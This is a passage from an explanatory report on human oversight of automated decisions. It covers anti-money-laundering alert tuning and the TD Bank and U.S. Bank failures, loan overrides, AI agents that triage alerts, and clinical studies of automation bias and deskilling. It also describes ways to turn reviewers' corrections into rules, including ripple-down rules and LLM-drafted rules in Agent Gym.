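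There doesn't appear to be an official count of alerts, or of the share that lead to reports. The industry usually estimates that 90% to 95% of alerts are false positives. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) attributes this estimate to the research firm Datos Insights in 2023. If 5% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, the banks' 2.193 million reports would imply roughly 22 to 44 million alerts. This is a rough guess, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert.

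### Tuning a threshold

Because so many alerts are useless, a bank has good reason to adjust its scenarios. Staff do this by comparing cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. They already know the outcomes of the cases above the threshold because analysts reviewed them. Investigators have to review a sample of the cases below it, which the software would normally ignore.

Suppose our $10,000 scenario produces these results each month:

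| Sent in five days | Customers | Alerts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to $9,999 | 3,000 | 0 | Unknown |
| $10,000 to $11,999 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| $12,000 or more | 3,000 | 3,000 | 230 |

Raising the threshold to $12,000 would remove 1,980 useless alerts and 20 that would have led to reports. Each alert takes half an hour to review, so analysts would save 1,000 hours a month. The share of alerts that led to reports would rise from 5% to 7.7%, so the scenario would look better even though the bank would miss 8% of the reports it used to file.

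Before deciding, the bank could investigate 300 of the 3,000 customers below the current threshold. If three cases led to reports, the bank would estimate that it was missing about 30 a month, though with so small a sample the real number could be from about 6 to 87. If 30 of the 300 led to reports, the threshold would already be too high. The bank could also raise the threshold to $12,000 for long-standing customers and keep it at $10,000 for new accounts.

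Closed alerts can't replace this sample because they cover only customers the software flagged. They show how often it flagged harmless payments above $10,000, but a bank could review all 5,000 alerts perfectly and still learn nothing about the 3,000 customers below the threshold. Sampling below the threshold also can't find suspicious payments of a kind that no scenario covers. To find those, a bank needs a list of its payment types showing which ones it monitors, a random sample of unflagged accounts, and referrals from employees.

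U.S. Bank carried out this kind of test and then ignored the results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank capped the number of alerts from six of its 22 scenarios. Investigators regularly sampled cases just below the caps, and in the year to November 2011, on average, half of the transactions they reviewed led to a report. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

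U.S. Bank limited its alerts because of staffing. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. When it later reviewed old transactions, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on $318 million of activity that the limits had hidden. The FFIEC tells examiners that banks shouldn't set the volume of alerts solely to suit existing staff.

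The regulators also expect the bank's compliance officer or senior management to approve most changes to monitoring, and someone independent to validate the system. These expectations matter because the Federal Reserve's guidance on models may not cover a fixed dollar threshold.

### TD Bank's frozen scenarios

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on these reports. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted, from at least 2014 until late 2022 the bank removed at least nine monitoring scenarios, added none, and made no substantive changes to the settings of existing ones.

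FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds detail that TD Bank neither admitted nor denied, except where it overlaps with the guilty plea. FinCEN counts a dozen new scenarios between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts differ slightly on when the freeze began. They agree on the main gaps:

| Activity | What TD Bank failed to change |
|---|---|
| Large cash deposits by businesses | It switched off scenarios in 2011 for a temporary review and left them off until late 2022 |
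| Accounts that take deposits in one place and quickly pay out in another | It switched off two scenarios in 2013, and one was still idle seven or eight years later |
| Payments involving high-risk countries | It didn't update the list that its scenarios used after 2013 |
| Zelle, a service for paying other people by phone | It launched the service in April 2017 but had no dedicated scenario until February 2023 |
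| Domestic electronic transfers and most cheques | It left them out of automated monitoring from about 2011 |

Because of the last gap, TD Bank's software didn't check 92% of transactions between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Most of that money was probably legitimate, since it included ordinary wages and bills. But three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and five employees helped one of them.

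TD Bank had scenarios for monitoring Zelle payments, but they were not much use. In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for larger bank transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. Zelle's limit for personal customers was $10,000 in 30 days, so a sender would have had to use over 90% of that limit in five days to trigger an alert. TD Bank told a regulator that it was monitoring Zelle with these scenarios.

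The freeze was partly due to replacing the software. According to FinCEN, TD Bank stopped changing scenarios during an upgrade that began in late 2016. The bank expected to finish in October 2017 but didn't do so until December 2019. It then began considering other suppliers and limited changes again, and the new system only started to go live in August 2024. Pausing changes during an upgrade is sensible because staff can't easily test two changes at once, but TD Bank's pause had no firm end, and the bank had no effective manual checks to cover the gaps.

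### Who knew at TD Bank?

Employees proposed monitoring domestic electronic transfers in 2012, and an executive rejected the idea. Another employee pointed out the gap in 2019 and 2020. In 2013 the OCC, the bank's main regulator, criticised the bank's procedures for adding scenarios, and internal auditors found much the same problem in 2020. Three sets of consultants also reported weaknesses.

The Justice Department found that the chief anti-money-laundering officer and the officer responsible for US compliance knew of serious, long-standing deficiencies. The boards knew about some of the regulators' and auditors' concerns. But FinCEN found no evidence that, until late in the period, anyone had told executive management or the boards about the paused scenarios and missing coverage. The compliance officer generally didn't review changes to scenarios and left their approval to a subordinate.

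Money was the main reason for inaction. Executives expected each department's budget to stay flat, and one internal message called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely necessary. When staff reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would reduce false alerts or make no difference.

TD Bank also had a warning in February 2018, when a US competitor, apparently U.S. Bank, settled a case partly over having stopped its threshold tests. TD's future compliance officer told colleagues that TD tested below every threshold, but by then it had effectively stopped. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

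People noticed some of the laundering that the software missed. Branch employees reported a group that was depositing large amounts of cash, but an investigations manager told them not to send more referrals about it for six months, and some concluded that the activity was acceptable. The compliance officer was the only person who received regular reports showing the group's unusual purchases of bank cheques, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

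### The penalties

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1.435 billion fine and $452 million forfeiture |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion |
| OCC | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million |

These amounts total about $3.76 billion, but TD Bank owed less because the authorities credited some payments against others (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea* that the Justice Department had never before sought that maximum. The department counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, which comes to about $1.8 billion. A 20% reduction brings that close to TD Bank's actual fine. The IRS attributes the reduction to partial cooperation and repairs to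 the programme in *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

TD Bank also agreed to outside monitors, for three years under the Justice Department and four under FinCEN. An independent consultant must search old transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. As with the kidney equation, past cases still needed review after the rule was fixed. Late reports may still help investigators, but they can't stop transfers made years ago.

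### Loan applications that go to an underwriter

An underwriter is an employee who judges whether to lend. Suppose our bank's cut-off score is 600, and it refers every application scoring from 580 to 619. The underwriter can look at things the score leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. In one month, the results might be:

| Score | Referred | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
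| 580 to 599 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 600 to 619 | 500 | 425 | 75 |

The 100 approvals below the cut-off are low-side overrides, and the 75 refusals above it are high-side overrides. The bank should record a specific reason for each override, since one like "good customer" would be too vague to check later.

Lenders track low-side overrides partly because too many of them make the cut-off meaningless. Tracking also lets lenders check whether the underwriters chose well. For example, underwriters might approve 100 applicants scoring 580 to 599, a range in which the model predicts that 10% will default. If only four default, the underwriters are probably finding good borrowers whom the model scores too low. If 18 default, they are probably choosing badly. Lenders should compare these loans with the prediction for the same scores rather than with loans above the cut-off, which were safer to begin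 with.

The bank should also keep these 100 loans separate when it checks the model's accuracy. Underwriters picked the borrowers for reasons outside the score, so their repayments don't show how well the other 400 people would have repaid. If the bank mixed these loans in with ordinary ones, it might conclude that low scores are safer than they are and lower the cut-off.

High-side overrides are harder to judge because refused applicants leave no repayment record. A second underwriter can reread a sample of the files without seeing the first decision. The bank can also compare override rates across offices and employees. If one office refuses 30% of applicants who pass the cut-off and the others refuse 10%, the bank should find out why.

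Both kinds of override can also introduce discrimination that wasn't in the score. Underwriters might accept a new job as a good reason for some applicants but not for others with similar files. The bank would notice only if it compared approvals and refusals across customer groups.

### AI agents that investigate alerts

Analysts spend much of their time collecting account histories, identity documents and earlier alerts. Banks have started to give this work to AI agents. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

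In October 2026, the banking software company FIS began selling US banks an agent that gathers evidence, links each statement to its source and recommends a decision. An analyst must confirm the decision before any case closes. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, expects it to cut the time for first reviews by more than 90%, for deeper investigations by about 98%, and for writing the report's narrative by more than 80%. The Paypers notes that these figures are projections, not results from live use.

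A 98% cut would reduce a two-hour investigation to less than two and a half minutes. That may be enough time to read a summary and confirm it, but not to look for evidence the agent missed.

Starling, a British bank, has gone further with an agent that investigates an alert, writes the record and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) points out that the bank hasn't published its false-positive rate or the extent to which people review those decisions. In 2024 Britain's financial regulator fined Starling about €34 million over its financial crime controls. The regulator found, among other things, that the bank had no formal method for testing its screening systems, so Starling has particular reason to publish test results.

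McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, says it has seen banks cut the human time spent on these investigations by more than 40%. It also found that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when it compared them with checklists, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. However, a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. McKinsey estimates that 30% to 50% of the agents in a system may have to do quality checks and keep decisions traceable.

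Researchers have also built agents that draft the reports. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) divides the work among agents that plan, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check the draft against the rules. Investigators then review and refine the draft. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) also keeps human review before submission. In most of these systems, people still decide whether to close a case or file a report, though this is unclear for Starling. The US examiners' manual describes the final decision maker as an individual or a committee.

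McKinsey describes one large bank where AI agents prepare risk assessments of corporate borrowers, halving the time credit officers spend on analysis. This work is closer to assisting an underwriter than to deciding on the loan.

None of these sources reports how many suspicious cases the agents wrongly closed or recommended closing. Investigators could measure this by auditing a random sample of those cases without seeing the agent's reasoning. The agents also investigate only the alerts they receive, so an agent at TD Bank would have missed the unmonitored cheques. Agents could still help close such gaps if the bank used the money they save to monitor more payments and lower its alert thresholds. U.S. Bank and TD Bank both limited alerts because staff were expensive, and a bank that uses agents only to cut staff would leave the same gaps.

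## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Suppose a hospital's software makes 1,000 wrong recommendations in a year. The hospital's triggers send 600 of them to human reviewers, who catch 70%, or 420. The other 580 go ahead, 400 because nobody reviewed them and 180 because a reviewer approved them.

| Change | Errors reviewed | Errors stopped | Errors that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 420 | 580 |
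| Reviewers catch 90% | 600 | 540 | 460 |
| Triggers escalate 80% | 800 | 560 | 440 |
| Both | 800 | 720 | 280 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 300 | 210 | 290 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 400 errors, because they never see those cases. A one-point improvement stops more errors at the weaker step, which here is escalation. Raising the escalation rate by ten percentage points would stop 70 more errors, while raising the reviewers' catch rate by the same amount would stop 60 more.

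The two steps also affect each other. If the hospital escalates 80% without hiring anyone, and hurried reviewers catch only half, they stop 400 errors, fewer than before. The 70% is only an assumption. Researchers have tested how often clinicians notice errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

### Clinicians who got wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

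Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The error-free group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the flawed-advice group did so in 76.1%. These figures appear to cover all six cases. If so, and if both groups did equally well when the advice was good, the flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the three cases where the advice was wrong.

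No group in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated fictional versions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have none, one or more of three conditions (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), and each condition had its own treatment.

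Everyone handled three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions the AI got wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
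| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. They had ticked a box confirming that the message expressed no opinion, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

The effect may fade with practice. The rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with the message than without AI among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and 13 points higher among the other 181. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. The study was also an online survey, and the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would hide some right predictions and show some wrong ones.

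Wrong AI advice can sway reviewers even more in image reading. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the reviewers in the opening example caught errors at the rates these radiologists did when the AI was wrong, they would stop 119 (inexperienced) or 273 (very experienced) instead of 420.

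Part of the problem may be that wrong advice misleads clinicians whatever its source. In another experiment in the same paper, people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

### How far the experiments apply to real work

Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test. The doctor is also responsible for the outcome and may be more careful as a result.

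There is some evidence that human reviewers catch the system's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks like their own. Many of the studies that found clear bias had used online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that doctors weren't simply copying it. But the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how many the doctors would have caught.

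Errors are also much rarer in real work than in these experiments, which makes them harder to catch. A physician who finds one mistake in six cases may become suspicious of the rest, but is less likely to do so after hundreds of good recommendations. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the women had cancer.

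### Colonoscopy without the AI

Automation bias affects decisions made with the software. Doctors who use AI regularly could also become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its errors.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done with it off in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

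The AI may have caused only part of this, or none of it. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations had also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how many growths they find.

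Detection was also low with the software on. The Hospitalist gives a rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the centres adopted it. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so this result suggests that something else changed at the centres. It could also mean that doctors had begun searching less carefully, with or without the software.

A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

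| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found that neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse after AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the improvement didn't last. The trial can't rule out a modest decline, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also didn't count smaller growths, which the Polish study included.

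The size of the growths matters because a doctor could find more of them overall and still miss the dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a three-year Japanese study, accepts that doctors' detection without AI did not decline, but notes that examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so patients in the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

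*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats loss of skill as a possibility supported by only one study, which is open to other explanations. That reading is fair, and the Norwegian results further weaken the case that skills decline. A hospital can check for such a decline by switching the AI off on random days and comparing each doctor's results over time.

### Loan officers and fraud analysts

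There is less evidence on this from finance. The best-known studies compare people with models or test whether people's adjustments help, but they don't give professionals deliberately wrong advice.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay. They did better with a model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the model was and didn't rely on it less when it did badly. These workers weren't loan officers, who have training and may know the borrower.

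Studies of professionals give mixed results. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes a randomised experiment at a car-loan company in which loans approved by an algorithm were more profitable than loans approved by human underwriters. The gap was largest for risky and complicated loans, the kind a bank would normally refer to a person. But *Machine + Man*, by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), reported that business lenders who could adjust a model's assessment, using what they knew about their customers, made better credit decisions than lenders who couldn't.

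In fraud detection, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations of a model's score helped professional analysts review online payments, and found no evidence that they did. None of these studies measures how often investigators notice that an AI agent has wrongly cleared a suspicious customer.

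### Why reviewers miss errors

Time pressure makes reviewers' errors larger, though perhaps not more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25% only 67 times. The advice led them to correct a mistake in 29 of those cases and to abandon a correct answer in the other 38. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in about 7% of assessments with or without a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The numbers were too small for a formal statistical test.

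The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. A payment system that lets an analyst accept a decision with one click but asks for a written reason to reject it also makes correction more work. The bank could ask for a short reason in both cases.

An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw or make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group saw only GPT-4's diagnosis, another saw its list of five possible diagnoses, a third saw its step-by-step reasoning, and a control group got no help. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. When GPT-4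 was wrong, radiologists who saw that reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, while those who saw the list followed its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

This evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it gave its reasoning and seven when it gave a list, and they weren't all the same cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared. In an earlier experiment, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy with a biased model only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

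A reviewer also needs something to compare the advice with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A doctor who has examined the patient can notice that a summary leaves out a symptom, but a remote physician who sees only the summary can't.

Disagreeing can be risky for the reviewer. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI may have to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer. Pay can also influence reviewers. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studied loan officers whose pay depended partly on how much they lent. When an applicant failed the cut-off, some officers changed the information they had entered and ran the score again.

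### Which remedies work?

One possible remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Physicians who decided first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 85%. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources alone. The 3-point difference between the AI groups could easily be chance, but those who decided first scored 8.9 points lower than the other AI group on final diagnoses and next steps.

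That doesn't settle the question, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors. People who closely follow advice that is usually right will do well. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) did include wrong advice, in an online experiment about food. Participants accepted less of the wrong advice when they had to answer first or take an extra step to see the AI's answer than when they just got an explanation, but they liked those designs less. Deciding first therefore seems most useful where a wrong approval would do serious harm and the reviewer has enough information to form an opinion.

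Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. The color depended on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

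The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, because language models can make the same mistakes. The hospital should test the lights on real errors before relying on them.

Planted test cases are the best way to measure reviewers' performance. If a bank hides 100 wrong recommendations among its analysts' ordinary cases and they catch 70, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The mammogram study used much the same method in a working clinic. The bank has to withdraw each test case before it affects a customer. It should also use the results to fix the process rather than punish analysts, who may otherwise start rejecting too many recommendations. There is less evidence that planted cases improve reviewing. In laboratory searches for rare objects,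 short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback have reduced misses, but this may not apply to checking a diagnosis, which is a different task from searching an image for a weapon.

Second readers, whether human or AI, shouldn't see the first reader's answer, because they need to judge independently. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. Even independent readers miss things, and standard double reading in the MASAI trial missed about a quarter of cancers.

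None of these trials tested a limit on the number of cases per reviewer. A limit still makes sense, because a reviewer with two minutes can't do ten minutes of checking, but the hospital would have to set it by measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch at different workloads. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes reserving second reviews for severe, irreversible, uncertain or disputed cases, which would reduce the workload, but the paper does not test this proposal.

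Feedback on outcomes should help reviewers learn when to trust the system. Experienced clinicians did better in Jabbour and colleagues' study, which is consistent with this. Feedback works best when it arrives soon and covers approvals as well as rejections, which is rarely possible for loans. Training in AI isn't enough by itself, since the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of it and wrong advice still misled them.

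### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that the requirement then makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system fails, officials can blame the person who approved the decision instead of the people who bought or built the software.

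Cigna's refusals, on which doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds each, show how this could happen.

The main reply is that reviewers do catch some errors, and that a system without them could be worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of possible neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view. Everett and colleagues' results also support the reply. Physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer improved their final decisions in 52 cases after seeing it and made them worse in 12.

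Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He doesn't claim that reviewers never help. The studies of reviewers support his demand for evidence, because the same arrangement can work well for one task and badly for another. A hospital could meet that demand by planting errors during a silent trial. If its reviewers caught only 30% of the planted errors, they would stop 180 of the 1,000 errors in the opening example, and the hospital would need better software or a narrower use for it before going live.

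## Can reviewers' corrections update the system, and can AI draft the updates?

Overriding a wrong recommendation doesn't change the rule behind it, but the reviewer's correction could help someone fix that rule. Since the 1980s, researchers in Australia have worked on a way for experts to make such fixes without a programmer. Some newer designs have AI draft the fix.

### Ripple-down rules

UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page from the website of the method's inventor, Paul Compton, describes building a system while people are already using it. Compton and a colleague argued in 1990 that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion, but can justify it in a particular case. So when the software gets a case wrong, a pathologist says what makes that case different, rather than having to write down everything about potassium in advance.

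Suppose a laboratory's software adds comments to potassium results, and its first rule labels anything above 6.0 mmol/L as dangerously high. Then a sample arrives in which red blood cells have burst and leaked potassium, so the result may be falsely high. The pathologist corrects the comment and adds an exception. Later, a damaged sample comes from a patient with kidney failure, whose potassium may really be high, so the pathologist adds an exception to the exception:

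| Rule | Condition | Comment | Case that prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Potassium above 6.0 | Dangerously high; treat urgently | Patient A, aged 45, intact sample |
| 2, exception to 1 | Red cells have burst | Unreliable; repeat the test | Patient B, aged 70, damaged sample |
| 3, exception to 2 | eGFR below 15 | May be truly high; repeat urgently | Patient C, aged 62, damaged sample, eGFR of 9 |

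The last rule that fits the case supplies the comment. *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains that each new exception branches from the rule that gave the wrong answer, so the rest of the tree stays the same. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) includes a tree with five levels of exceptions.

The software also stores the case that prompted each rule. When the pathologist writes rule 2, the software compares patient B with patient A, and the pathologist has to pick a condition true of B but not of A. Burst red cells would pass this check, but so would "aged over 60", and doctors following that rule would distrust a dangerous result in any older patient. The check would have blocked the age condition if patient A had been 65.

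The stored cases therefore protect only some of the laboratory's earlier correct answers. The laboratory could protect more of them by rerunning last month's reports with the new rule and reading every comment that changed.

Pathologists have used the method for decades. In one early hospital system, a staff pathologist added more than 950 rules in nine months as part of routine work. Another laboratory later built more than 16,000 rules, according to UNSW. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports, based on one supplier's logs, that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them quickly no matter how large the rule base became.

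Beamtree sells the RippleDown software, and its *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) covers 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011. RippleDown cleared 85.4% of them automatically, which left about 1.1 million for a person to check. It holds a report back if it doesn't recognise the pattern of results, or if the pathologist who wrote the rules wanted that pattern checked. The 85.4% measures how much checking the laboratories avoided, not how many comments were right.

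### What overrides can reveal

With ripple-down rules, an expert has to notice the error. Clinicians who override an alert sometimes describe an error in a comment. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians kept replying that the patient was already on insulin, and researchers found that the alert's logic missed some earlier doses. In another study the paper cites, override comments helped researchers find faults in 26% of rules.

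Vanderbilt's clinicians wrote 85,886 comments in a year, which would take about 240 hours to read at ten seconds each. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and two physicians independently summarised the same comments. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness and the physicians 2.7, with little difference in clarity or accuracy. Liu and colleagues also call GPT-4's summaries significantly more useful, but the usefulness scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

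The study didn't test whether the summaries lead to better alerts. A common reason for overriding an alert may not indicate a fault in the alert. For example, many patients decline a flu vaccine, but the reminder was still appropriate. A single comment about a missed insulin dose could matter more than a hundred about declined vaccines, so the summary should include rare reasons as well as common ones.

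### Agent Gym: turning a comment into a rule

A language model can also write the new rule. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud that corrects an AI agent's output with a separate layer of rules, leaving the agent itself unchanged. Staff can therefore switch off a bad rule without touching the agent. The researchers built a version for processing invoices.

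Suppose the agent rejects a $300 cleaning invoice because it has no purchase order number, and an accounts expert comments that small cleaning jobs don't need one. The language model drafts a rule to accept any invoice under $500 that the agent rejected for lacking one. The software checks the rule's format, confirms it matches the cleaning invoice, and looks for other matches in a sample of old cases.

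If the rule also matches a $400 software invoice that did need a number, the language model tries to narrow the rule, perhaps to cleaning services. It gets up to three attempts. The expert then sees the rule, with a warning about any unwanted matches that remain, and must approve every rule before it goes live. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest that some rules may also need a manager's approval.

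These checks show which sampled invoices a rule would match, not whether the new decision is right, so the claim that they guarantee a correct rule is too strong. The sample may also contain no examples of a rare kind of invoice. The model could also make the rule too narrow. If it added the cleaning company's name, the rule would pass the checks, but the agent would still reject invoices from other cleaning companies.

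Some rules also use a language model to work out the corrected values. The expert can see exactly when such a rule will apply, but not every correction it will make.

Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues have published working code with software tests, but no figures on whether the corrections make the agent more accurate. They haven't yet built queues for reviewing old rules, records of how well each rule performs, or a way to retire rules automatically.

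### Candidate entries for a company's ontology

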